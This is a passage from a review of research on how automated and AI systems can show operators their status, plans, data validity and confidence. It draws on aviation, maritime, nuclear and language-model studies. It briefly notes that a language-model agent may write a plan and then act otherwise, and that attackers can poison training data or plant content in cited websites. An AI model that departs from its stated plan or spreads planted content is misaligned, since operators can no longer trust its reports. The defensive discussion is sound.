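where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.90) ≈ 1.28. A *d′* of zero means that she accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A negative *c* means that she leans towards accepting.

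Suppose the dispatcher receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. With the old display she accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Here are two ways in which a new display might change this:

| | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | Right advice rejected (of 80) | Wrong advice caught (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old display | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.28 | −0.64 | 8 | 10 |
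| New display A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.64 | −0.82 | 4 | 10 |
| New display B | 0.90 | 0.36 | 1.64 | −0.46 | 8 | about 13 |

Both new displays raise sensitivity from 1.28 to 1.64. With display A, the dispatcher catches no more bad routes than before, but she rejects fewer good ones, so her overall accuracy rises from 82% to 86%. With display B, her accuracy rises only to about 85%, but she catches roughly three more bad routes. If a bad route means that a hospital runs out of blood, display B is much better. A researcher who reported only *d′* would miss this difference, and one who reported only accuracy would recommend the wrong display. Some experiments on course-of-action advice have produced gains more like A's than B's, so it's important to report *H* and *F* separately.

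*F* is hard to estimate because good systems make few errors. With 20 wrong recommendations and a true rate of 0.50, the standard error is about 0.11, so a single dispatcher's fall from 0.50 to 0.36 could easily be due to chance. Experimenters can add errors, but operators may then become more suspicious than they would be at work.

Two outcomes can also look better than they are. An operator may rightly override the system but make the wrong correction, such as replacing one flooded route with another, and Chen and colleagues add a fifth category for this. A dispatcher may also reject a bad route only because she always prefers the motorway. This counts as a correct rejection even though she knows nothing about the map. Chen and colleagues suggest counting how many other sources people consult before deciding, which would help to distinguish informed acceptance from habit, as would asking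 them factual questions.

### Is situation awareness a sound concept?

Some researchers think these efforts measure the wrong thing. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warns of the circular reasoning described earlier and accepts the term "situation awareness" as a description of a phenomenon but not as a cause.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, make a broader criticism of folk models, using complacency about automation as their main example. They argue that these models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence could falsify them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. They want researchers to study the characteristics of human performance instead of uncertain states of mind. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, adds that when we say someone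 "lost" awareness, we are only judging, after the event, that we now know more than she did. Investigators may then blame the operator and stop looking for other causes.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust, and that researchers can define each by how they measure it. They describe situation awareness as the "diagnosis of the continuous state of a dynamic world". Since the world has a true state, a diagnosis can be wrong. They also distinguish awareness from performance and from choosing what to do.

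Situation awareness can be tested, despite Dekker and Hollnagel's objection that it can't. Before the van leaves, a tester can find out whether the dispatcher knows that the map predates the flood. Evidence can also count against the theory, since the average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance is lower than a strong version would predict. Endsley's defence is that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. That is reasonable if researchers say in advance which kinds should matter. If they decide after seeing which correlations are significant, the objection holds, because no result could then count against the theory.

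Designers also need to measure more than performance. If the dispatcher accepts a bad route, they need to know whether to make the warning larger, reword it or give her more time. Asking her what she noticed and understood can help them decide.

A rival theory keeps the concept of situation awareness but attributes it to the system rather than the individual. *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton et al., 2006) proposes that each agent in a system has its own awareness, which may differ from other agents' awareness as long as it is compatible with theirs. Because agents have different purposes, sharing everything is often undesirable. In slides from 2023, Stanton explicitly includes non-human agents and adds that one agent may compensate when another's awareness deteriorates. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker from the same school, argues that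 systems, not people, lose situation awareness. Endsley disagrees, arguing that only people are aware of anything and that a report or display just contains data.

The choice of theory changes what a tester would look for. A tester following Endsley would ask the dispatcher about the map, while one following Stanton would trace whether news of the flooded bridge reached the part of the system that needed it. On Stanton's view, it might not matter that the dispatcher never knew the map's date, provided the routing program updated the map in time. That is a fair way to judge a delivery service on an ordinary day, but it is less reassuring when the dispatcher's job is to catch the program's mistakes, because the program can't make up for her missing a fault that it has also failed to detect. *Measuring Situation Awareness* also found few tools for measuring awareness across a whole system, and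 the studies it examined mostly modelled that awareness instead of measuring it directly.

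## What the system is doing, for what goal, and what it will do next

Five of the eight kinds of knowledge on the National Academies list concern what the system is doing and will do next: its status, assignments, goal, progress on the current task and next action. An operator can know one of these without knowing the others.

She may also know that the system is on and working properly without knowing its mode, the set of rules that currently determines how it will respond to an input or event. A projected action is different from the outcome the system predicts. For example, "turn right in two minutes" is an action, while "pass the ferry with half a mile to spare" is an outcome.

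Suppose an operator on shore supervises a cargo ship that steers itself. She could be right about any of these and wrong about the next:

| She knows | She misses | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Status: the autopilot is on and healthy | Mode: it is holding a compass heading, not following the route | She expects a turn at the next waypoint, but the ship goes straight on |
| Mode: it is following the route | Assignment: the speed is hers to control | Nobody slows the ship for the harbour |
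| Assignment: it controls steering and speed | Goal: it is now trying to arrive on time, not to save fuel | She mistakes a burst of speed for a fault |
| Goal: it is trying to pass behind a ferry | Task progress: it is only halfway through the manoeuvre | She orders a new course too early |
| Task progress: it has nearly passed the ferry | Projected action: it will then turn back to its route | She tells a nearby ship that it will hold its course |

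In each row, what she knows is true, so checking it again would not reveal her mistake.

### Mode errors and automation surprise

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the system's current mode. On early Airbus A320s, pilots used the same knob to set either the angle of descent or the vertical speed. At landing speed, a 3.3-degree descent brings an aircraft down at roughly 800 feet per minute, but almost the same entry in vertical speed mode meant 3,300 feet per minute. French investigators considered a mix-up of this kind a likely explanation for the crash of an A320 near Strasbourg in 1992.

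An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, often because she was wrong about its mode. Sarter and Woods, who studied airline pilots' use of cockpit automation in the 1990s, called such automation "strong and silent" because it could do a great deal while giving little feedback. On a simple machine, the mode changes only when someone changes it, so the operator needs to remember only her last setting. An autopilot can also change mode by itself, for instance when it reaches the altitude the pilot selected, so a pilot who remembers her last instruction may still be wrong about the current mode.

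### The Boeing 737 MAX

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) analyses two accidents involving an automatic function that Boeing had deliberately kept in the background. The function was conventional software, not a learned model.

Boeing wanted to fit larger, more efficient engines to its 737. They did not fit under the wings, so engineers mounted them further forward and higher up. This made it easier for a pilot to raise the nose too steeply after take-off and risk a stall. Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated during manual flight that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilisers on the tail to push it down. On Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019, this went wrong in much the same way:

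1. A faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.
2. MCAS pushed the nose down. Nothing in the cockpit showed that MCAS was active.
3. The pilots tried to bring the nose back up.
4. MCAS pushed it down again.

The crashes killed 346 people. The Lion Air pilots could tell what the aircraft was doing, but they had no way of knowing that MCAS was active (status), that it was meant to prevent a stall (goal) or that it would push the nose down again (projected action). Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the 737 MAX, so the pilots had no mental model of it. By some accounts, Boeing told pilots about MCAS only after the first crash.

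Boeing had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, but later merged it with the failure light for another system. According to minutes of a company meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". But even a separate failure light might not have come on, since MCAS was responding as designed to a false reading. A light showing that MCAS was active would have been more useful, especially to pilots who had learned how to stop it.

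Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that every automatic function needs a display. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects for a loss of traction and saves thousands of lives a year. A driver has little use for a report on it during a skid. They also warn that displaying everything in a cockpit or control room would overload people. One reasonable test for whether a function needs a display is whether the operator might ever have to counteract it. Boeing's designers assumed that pilots would never need to counteract MCAS, but pilots were the only safeguard when the sensor failed.

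### When tasks change hands

The pilots and MCAS were both acting to control the aircraft's pitch. The opposite failure is also possible, where the operator thinks the system is doing a job that it has left to her. Both failures are more likely when the division of labour can change during the work.

Suppose that either a drone or its operator can control each of three things: the drone's altitude, speed and flight path. There are 2³ = 8 ways to divide the work. If the division can change in flight, the operator knows from her training only that all eight are possible, and she has to keep checking which one applies. With four drones, she has 12 assignments to track. Bhaskara notes that frequent replanning and retasking already demands a lot of attention from people who manage several vehicles. They are therefore likely to lose track of assignments when the assignments are changing fastest.

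A drone can tell its operator when the division of tasks between them changes. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, covers research in which a drone's message read "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". The message states both the operator's tasks and the drone's, so the operator doesn't have to work out her own. People who could exchange messages like this with the drone reported better awareness.

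Operators can easily miss or forget a message, so a permanent display of who controls what is a sensible addition. The system could also keep a task until the operator confirms that she has taken it over. That works for a drone that can circle while it waits, but not for a car that must hand back the steering within seconds.

### Showing actions and intentions

A label with the current mode is the simplest display, but operators can easily overlook it when the mode changes by itself. A drawing can show more. In the drone research, operators' awareness also improved when the display showed the aircraft's previous, present or projected flight path. A projected path shows the operator where the drone will turn, so she doesn't have to work it out from a list of coordinates. Drawing the old path next to the new one would also show her that the plan has changed.

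A system can also announce each manoeuvre. In an experiment by Guznov and colleagues (2020), people supervised a simple robot as it followed a track, and put it back whenever it strayed. One version of the robot reported what it had detected and what it was doing, such as turning left because of an obstacle on the right. Another version added that it was turning to avoid a collision. Adding this reason did not improve awareness, which is unsurprising, since people could easily guess why a robot would turn away from an obstacle. It also increased reported workload, mainly on the physical demand scale, and the researchers suspected the extra text was the cause.

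Announcing intentions can help when people could not have guessed them. In another study in the review, people flew with an automated wingman that countered missile threats. They reported lower workload when it communicated that it intended to support them and correct their errors. This may be because they were otherwise unsure whether they had to deal with a threat themselves.

### The Autonomous Squad Member

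The US Army Research Laboratory tested displays of predicted outcomes on the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot vehicle that travels with a squad of soldiers. Participants monitored the robot but did not control it.

In the first of these studies, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, assigned 45 students to three displays, with 15 students each. All three showed the robot as an icon on a predefined path. The first display used green, yellow and red icons for the current state of four resources: perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications. The second added coloured zones for shelling, communications and terrain, which could help or endanger the robot. The third added a second set of icons, predicting the state of each resource at the end of the route, and made uncertain zones fainter. The students worked through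 six scenarios and answered each of eight awareness questions 18 times. Four of the questions show the pattern:

| Question | Status only | Status and zones | Status, zones, predictions and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 61% | 88% | 89% |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

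The first display did not show the zones, so the large gaps in the last two rows are not a fair test. Boyce and colleagues therefore compared all three groups only on questions that everyone could answer. The groups differed significantly on a combined test of four such questions (p = 0.014), but their averages were 78%, 78% and 76%, and follow-up tests found no significant difference on any single question. The second and third groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.98). Reported workload was similar across the displays.

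This does not show that predictions are useless. None of the eight questions was about the future, so a student who knew exactly what would happen to the battery would have gained no credit for it. One question was about how many times the student had stopped to answer questions. The groups were also small, with 15 people in each. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of reaching significance only if the true difference is at least about one standard deviation, which is very large. Boyce and colleagues say the results are best treated as a pilot study.

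However, the students' comments suggest a problem with the third display. When asked which parts they had used or found useful, 12 of the 15 students in that group named the current status icons, and none named the predicted ones. The two sets of icons looked alike, and the students had no decisions to make based on the predictions.

Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, did ask about the future. They used four displays, each of which added to the one before:

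1. The robot's location, status and resources.
2. An icon for the reason behind its current action.
3. The predicted effect on its resources, with one to three red blocks for low, moderate or severe use.
4. Uncertainty about that prediction, with some of the blocks semi-transparent.

When the robot met an obstacle and reacted, the experimenters paused the simulation and asked participants about its status, its reasons and the outcomes it predicted. The choice of display made no difference to answers about status. People with the third display did better than those with the second on questions about reasons, and better than those with the first or second on questions about outcomes. The fourth display was not significantly better than any of the others. Trust followed a similar pattern, and workload did not differ between displays.

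Bhaskara takes this as evidence that too much information can overwhelm operators. The result only weakly supports this, because the fourth display was not significantly worse than the third either. Showing uncertainty may have reduced awareness slightly, or the small difference may have been chance. The third display helped partly because people could read the answers to questions about predicted outcomes from its blocks. It also helped with questions about reasons, even though the second display already included the reasons. Perhaps seeing that a detour would save battery helped people understand why the robot took it. But the second display did no better than the first on those questions, which would be surprising if people had read the icon. Skraaning and colleagues describe the effects on awareness as small.

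A year later, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, reported on 60 people who monitored the robot while also looking for threats around it. Fuller displays again led to higher awareness and trust, with no difference in reported workload. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, people's eyes rested on the displays for longer when they showed more information. Even if the extra reading doesn't make soldiers feel busier, it leaves them less time to look for threats.

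### Navigators and a collision-avoidance system

Most of the experiments in the 2022 review used students or members of the public, but van de Merwe later tested a ship display with professional navigators. His thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes how he first observed and interviewed 11 navigators for a goal-directed task analysis, then refined the design in workshops with five. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) sorts the resulting information into layers: what the system has perceived, its reasoning, its decisions and its planned actions. For example, a navigator might see that the system has detected a ferry to the right, must give way under the rules, has decided to do so, and will turn right in two minutes.

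In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment used 16 traffic situations of varying complexity and four displays that showed different layers.

The navigators' awareness improved as the display showed more information, and their workload did not increase. Complex traffic reduced awareness overall, but with more information on the display, the navigators understood the system's reasoning as well as they did in simple traffic. This is stronger evidence than the Squad Member studies provide, because the participants knew the job and the benefit appeared in complex traffic, where they most needed help.

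However, the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. A ship's officer may have several minutes to spare, but the same display could be harmful in a faster vehicle. The experiment tested whether navigators understood the system, not whether they would have taken over at the right moment.

In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) found less consistent benefits. Participants preferred the layers that helped them see what would happen next, but the layers did not improve every level of awareness. Some participants also tended to become passive in their decisions. A navigator who already sees a plausible manoeuvre on the screen may stop considering what she would have done herself.

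Teaching people beforehand how the system works could reduce how much they have to read during an encounter. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people an imperfect decision aid for a simplified collision-avoidance task. People followed the aid's advice more often and performed better if they had learned in advance which features of the situation it used. This does not show that they became better at spotting its mistakes.

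### Nuclear control rooms

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report the most realistic tests. They ran three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator.

The first two experiments concerned automation that controls individual components, such as a controller that regulates a valve or an interlock that prevents an unsafe action. The improved displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component and gave details of controllers and programs on separate screens. Spoken messages reported what the automation was doing. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the operators responded faster to upsets, detected more deviations in the process, achieved more of their goals and found the task less complex. They rated their own awareness higher only in the second experiment,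 when the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

In the third experiment, the automation ran the plant's cold start-up procedures while the crew monitored it and stepped in if it stopped. Without the new displays, operators had to infer what the automation was doing from readings such as temperatures and pressures. The new displays showed the current part of the sequence, any alerts, what the automation had already done and what it would do next. They covered most of the information discussed in this section, yet had no measurable effect on awareness, workload or achievement of goals. Operators with the displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked plant information less often.

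One explanation is that the operators could not monitor the plant and the automation at the same time, and the new screens drew their attention away from the plant. A crew member might follow the start-up sequence closely and overlook a drifting pressure. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the principle to automation that acts as an agent. But in the third experiment the automation did more than in the others, and information about it appeared only on separate screens. We cannot tell from the results which difference mattered. If it was the separate screens, designers could fix the problem by showing the agent's next action beside the valve or pump it is about to operate.

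### When the system changes its plan

A displayed plan shows what the system would do if nothing changed. Suppose that before each step there is a 10% chance that new information will make the system replan. The chance that the *k*th step on the display will happen as shown is then

0.9^*k*

If each step of a system's plan has a 90% chance of going as predicted, the chance that the plan has held so far is 90% at the next step, 59% at the fifth and 35% at the tenth. These figures assume that the chance is the same at every step, but they show why an operator should rely on the start of a plan more than the end. A display that draws the whole route in the same solid line makes every part look equally certain.

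A better display would fade the later part of the route or show what it depends on. A ship's display might show that the ship will turn right in two minutes unless the ferry slows down. The navigator then knows to watch the ferry, and will not be surprised if it slows down and the plan changes. The system must identify the conditions its plan depends on, which is easier for a planner with explicit rules than for a neural network that outputs steering commands directly.

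The system can announce when its plan changes, but if it replans every few seconds, the announcements will become a nuisance and people may start to ignore them. The designer could limit them to changes that affect something the operator has to do or has told someone else. The designer could also make the system keep its current plan unless a new one is considerably better. A ship would then sometimes take a slightly longer route, but its operator could rely on the plan.

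The experiments above varied what people saw but not how often the system departed from its displayed plan, so they don't settle which approach works best. In Boyce and colleagues' study, the robot never left its predefined path, so its plan always matched what it did. For a ship or a drone, the designer can at least draw the path from the same plan that controls the steering, but a language-model agent may write out a plan and then do something else.

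## Whether the system's data are sound

A system can follow its displayed plan exactly and still fail because its data are wrong. For example, the dispatcher's routing program may send a van towards the flooded bridge because nobody has updated its map. Data are valid if they are accurate, complete, recent and genuine enough for the decision at hand, so last week's map is valid on an ordinary day but not during a flood.

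Validity is different from the system's confidence in its output, because a program normally calculates its confidence as if its inputs were true. Suppose the program gives the van a 95% chance of arriving on time by the river road. If the map is wrong about the bridge, the chance is more like 5%. A dispatcher who thinks there is a 30% chance that the map is wrong should expect the van to be on time with probability

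0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

The screen would still show 95%. Missing and falsified data have the same effect. A program that has received no reports of closures may treat every road as open, and a forged report that the motorway is shut would lead it to give the river road the same confidence score.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

The National Academies committee describes a model by Endsley and Jones (2012) that assigns one kind of uncertainty to each level of situation awareness and adds a fourth for the decision.

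| Kind | What is uncertain | For the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Data (level 1) | Whether the inputs are complete, credible, consistent, recent and clear | The last report on the bridge is six hours old |
| Comprehension (level 2) | Whether the system has combined and classified the data correctly | The program may have treated a weight limit as a closure |
| Projection (level 3) | Whether events will go as the system predicts | The river may rise faster than forecast |
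| Decision | Whether the chosen action will have the desired result | The van may be late even by the best route |

Each kind needs a different remedy. The dispatcher can find out the bridge's status by phoning someone who lives beside it, but she can't learn how fast the river will rise that way. She couldn't decide whether to make the call from a single confidence figure, even one that covered all four kinds. Errors in the data also carry through to the later stages, so a program can be wrong about the bridge even if it makes no mistakes in classifying, predicting or choosing.

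### Showing what went into the output

The most direct method is to list which inputs the system used and which it ignored. If the list includes a map and a traffic feed but not the county's flood warnings, the dispatcher knows to check the warnings herself. The list should also distinguish "no closures reported" from "no report received", since both look like an open road on a map. A log can show which inputs affected the route if the planner follows explicit rules. A neural network may receive an input that barely affects its output, so the designer has to test each input's effect by changing it, as with the shadow in the satellite image.

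Displays can also mark each item's age and source. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, proposes this for language-model agents that help the staff of a nuclear power plant. An agent that reports a closed valve would have to give the reading's source and time. Extracts from procedures would carry a revision number, and each plant reading would have a freshness threshold, after which the system would warn that the reading is stale. Hildebrandt has not tested this proposal in an experiment.

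A threshold is useful because people find it hard to interpret a report's age on its own, as the hour-old fog report in the convoy study showed. The right threshold depends on how fast conditions change. If a road has a 0.1% chance of opening or closing in any hour, a 12-hour-old report is still about 99% likely to be right. If the chance rises to 5% an hour during a flood, the same report is only about 64% likely to be right. A fixed threshold would produce needless warnings in ordinary weather or miss stale reports in a flood.

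When sources conflict, a program may average them or pick one, which hides the disagreement. If the highways agency lists a bridge as closed but phone location data show people still crossing it, the dispatcher should see both reports and the time of each. Agreement can also be misleading, because two traffic apps may copy the same feed.

Finally, the operator can have access to the raw data, such as the picture from a camera at the bridge. Looking at it takes time and some skill. But people and AI systems tend to interpret information differently, so she may notice water on the road that the system has classified as shadow.

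### The Mars-landing study

Do people judge advice better when they can see the information behind it? Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, asked novices, whom they recruited online, to play the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. The commander had to decide whether to land a probe, with advice from an "AI Mission Computer" whose answers the researchers had scripted. After six practice rounds, each participant completed ten trials:

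1. A third of the participants saw nothing about conditions on and around Mars. Another third viewed three screens, showing navigation satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry into the atmosphere. The rest viewed the same screens and answered a question about each. Everyone who saw the screens judged whether conditions were safe and then learned the computer's judgement, which was always right.
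2. All participants saw six charts of the computer's proposed trajectory, covering such things as heating and acceleration. Half of them only looked, while the other half marked each chart as good, bad or maybe.
3. They made a provisional decision to land or abort.
4. They saw the computer's recommendation and made a final decision.

The study had two phases of 90 people, with about 15 for each combination of screens and charts. In the first phase, the computer's recommendation was always right. In the second, it was right 60% of the time and failed in a particular kind of weather, which the researchers did not reveal.

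In the first phase, people who had seen the conditions made the same provisional decision as the computer 80–95% of the time, compared with 60–85% for those who had not (p = 0.0001). After the computer's recommendation appeared, all groups agreed with it about 90% of the time. People who had not seen the conditions reached that level by switching to the computer's answer, which worked only because the computer was always right.

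In the second phase, people who had seen the conditions followed the computer significantly less often when it was wrong (p = 0.0006). But their agreement with wrong advice fell only towards 40%, so some over-reliance remained.

Context probably helped because it let people judge the landing before they knew the computer's answer. The computer also failed in certain weather, and only people who saw the weather could learn its error boundary (the line between the cases it got right and those it got wrong). Srivastava and colleagues present their technique as a way of ordering information, with context before advice. But no group saw the context after the advice, so the benefit may have come from having the information at all. The context groups could also notice a contradiction if the computer rated conditions as risky and then recommended landing.

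Extra interaction with the suggestion had less clear effects. People who marked the charts agreed with the computer less often in the first phase, when it was always right, and their agreement was closer to the ideal 60% in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.09 and p = 0.12), so both may be due to chance. If the lower agreement in the first phase was a real effect, it may be because rating six charts separately makes a single doubtful chart seem more important than it is. The charts described only the computer's trajectory, so studying them more closely could not replace knowledge of the weather.

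Both additions increased workload. People who saw the conditions reported more effort and mental demand in both phases. In the first phase they also reported less frustration and thought they had performed better, but neither rating changed significantly in the second. Marking the charts raised mental demand and frustration. The task had no time limit, so the results don't show whether context would help a commander who had only 30 seconds.

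The study also provides only indirect evidence about data validity, because the conditions shown on the screens were always accurate. If both the computer and the participants had received a false weather report, the context would have made the wrong advice look better. A more direct test would give the computer an old report and the participants a current one.

### Stale context in language-model agents

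A language model works from its context, the text that software assembles for it each time it runs, such as instructions, earlier messages, documents and readings. Hildebrandt points out that this context is a snapshot. If an alarm sounds while an agent is writing its answer, the agent cannot take the alarm into account unless the software interrupts it or runs it again, so an answer that is well reasoned from the snapshot may still be unsafe for the plant. When several agents work together, their snapshots may be from different times, and a smooth conversation between them can hide this. Hildebrandt therefore wants the software to record when each agent last received new context and to let operators ask what has changed since a given time.

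Models may also use an old value when the current one is in their context. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-release operations and asked about the current state, such as which parcel was in a certain slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's failures were answers that hit the length limit. Given a summary of the current state instead of the log, both models answered all 40 correctly.

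The researchers looked for the cause in smaller open models. They trained a simple classifier to read the current value from a model's internal activity. When the model wrongly answered with an old value, the classifier still gave the current value an average probability of 85% in one model and 82% in another. The information was there, but the model had not selected it. Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the chance of copying a value equals its share of the network's attention (the weight the network gives to each part of its context). If the current value gets *r* times as much attention as each of *k* old values, its share is

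*r* / (*r* + *k*)

If an agent gives the current value three times as much attention as each of four old values, the current value still gets only 3/7 of the total, or 43%. An agent that has seen many updates to a deadline can therefore return an old deadline even though it gives the latest one more weight than any other.

A display that lists an agent's inputs does not show whether the agent acted on them. In tests of agents with long-term memory, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) identified 55 cases in which the agent had retrieved the latest correct value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. A list of retrieved memories would have falsely reassured the operator in the other 25.

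Dates don't always reveal a stale memory either. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user says that he cycles to work every day and, months later, that he has just broken his leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant should no longer plan a ride to work. The best model tested handled only 55.2% of 1,200 questions about such changes correctly. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in the questions, such as "since the user rides a bike every day" in a request for a bicycle maintenance plan.

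In the warehouse example, ordinary software can produce a summary of the current state from the log, because every operation follows a fixed rule. The agent can then use the summary, and the operator can inspect it. The broken leg example is harder because someone or something has to infer which older facts the injury affects.

### Whether citations help people catch errors

Chatbots often cite sources, which in principle lets people check their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions each and showed them answers from an invented chatbot, half of them wrong. When the answers came without explanations, adding links to sources raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. If these are treated as hit and false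 alarm rates, sensitivity (*d′*) rose from about −0.33 to 0.15. Sources therefore took people from worse than chance to slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They started below chance because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

The links helped even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. On questions where the chatbot was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time when they opened a source and 24.2% when they did not. Some of that gap may be because more careful people open sources. Most of those who opened a source still answered wrong, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate.

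Citations can also reassure people who never read them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that citations raised trust in a chatbot's answers even when the citations were random, while trust was lower when people checked them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), a study of 12 students and nine chat systems, found that rates of hovering over or clicking references stayed below 25% for every system, while satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Ouyang and Narechania also rated how current the references were, and the systems' averages ranged from 1.8 to 3.4 out of 4.

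A much larger experiment found little benefit from source labels alone. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, sometimes with source icons, and asked how accurate it was. Overall, people rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. They couldn't open the sources, so the experiment tested how seeing a label affects people's judgment, not whether checking the source helps. In the paper's interviews, people said that checking was laborious and that they preferred to see the relevant excerpt beside the claim.

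In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested an interface with 26 NASA researchers. It split a language model's answers into separate claims, matched each to evidence in scientific papers, and marked unsupported claims and omissions. Participants trusted the model less than they did with ordinary citations (3.68 versus 4.22 out of 7), but they kept about as much of its draft text. They also found the interface harder to use. More than half mentioned a lack of time, as they had about 20 minutes per task and the system was slow. The study measured how much text people changed, not whether they removed errors, so a few well-chosen corrections would barely have affected the result.

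Excerpts also have to be short enough to read. In a study with eight participants, *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that people struggled with long passages of evidence and wanted the relevant sentences highlighted.

### Falsified data and the limits of checking

Some bad data come from deliberate attacks. The National Academies committee distinguishes obvious attacks, such as shutting down a sensor, from subtle ones that alter the data flowing into a system. An operator will probably notice a blank camera feed, but a plausible false report may pass every check of its age and format. Attackers can also poison a system's training data, and a list of the system's current inputs would not reveal this.

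Attackers can also exploit the websites that AI search systems often cite. In controlled experiments, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) showed that content placed on these sites can enter both the systems' citations and their answers. Many of the sites let anyone with an ordinary account publish, so readers can infer little about who wrote a page from the site's name. The paper recommends auditing where a cited page came from, how it was published and how quickly the search system picked it up.

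An operator can't check every input. Even people whose job is to check often don't. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% of 30 peer reviewers did not thoroughly check the references in papers they reviewed, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people reviewing records of an agent's work missed small errors with large effects, and that asking them about every small choice would overburden them.

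Checking a random sample is cheaper, but it works only for some faults. If the dispatcher checks 10% of the program's inputs and recognises every bad one she sees, her chance of finding at least one of *m* bad inputs is roughly

1 − 0.9^*m*

A random check of 10% of road reports has an 88% chance of including at least one of 20 outdated reports, but only a 10% chance of including a single forged one. Sampling can therefore reveal that a feed has stopped updating, but it is a poor defence against someone who needs to change only one record.

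It is best to check the inputs that matter most to the decision. A program that recommends routes to a dispatcher, for example, could recalculate the route with each input changed and list the inputs that would alter its recommendation. If only a bridge's status would change it, the dispatcher needs to make just one phone call to check the bridge. This won't reveal a flood warning that never reached the program, so she also needs a source of information that doesn't pass through it.

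## How confident the system is

The dispatcher's routing program will sometimes choose a bad route even with a current map and fresh traffic reports, because traffic is hard to predict. The program may therefore show its confidence, its estimate of the probability that a particular output is right. A confidence of 80% is useful only if the dispatcher knows how often routes with that rating turn out to be good.

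### Confidence and calibration

A system is calibrated if its outputs are right as often as its confidence implies. Of 100 routes that the program rates at 80%, about 80 should get the van there on time. In symbols, for every level of confidence *p*,

P(right | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

To measure how far a system departs from this, researchers sort its outputs into bands by confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each band:

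ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |*c*_b − *a*_b|

Here *n*_b of the *N* outputs fall in band *b*, *c*_b is their average stated confidence and *a*_b is the share that are right.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, applied this to mathematics. In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each one before trying. After an audit, 87 conjectures remained:

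| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

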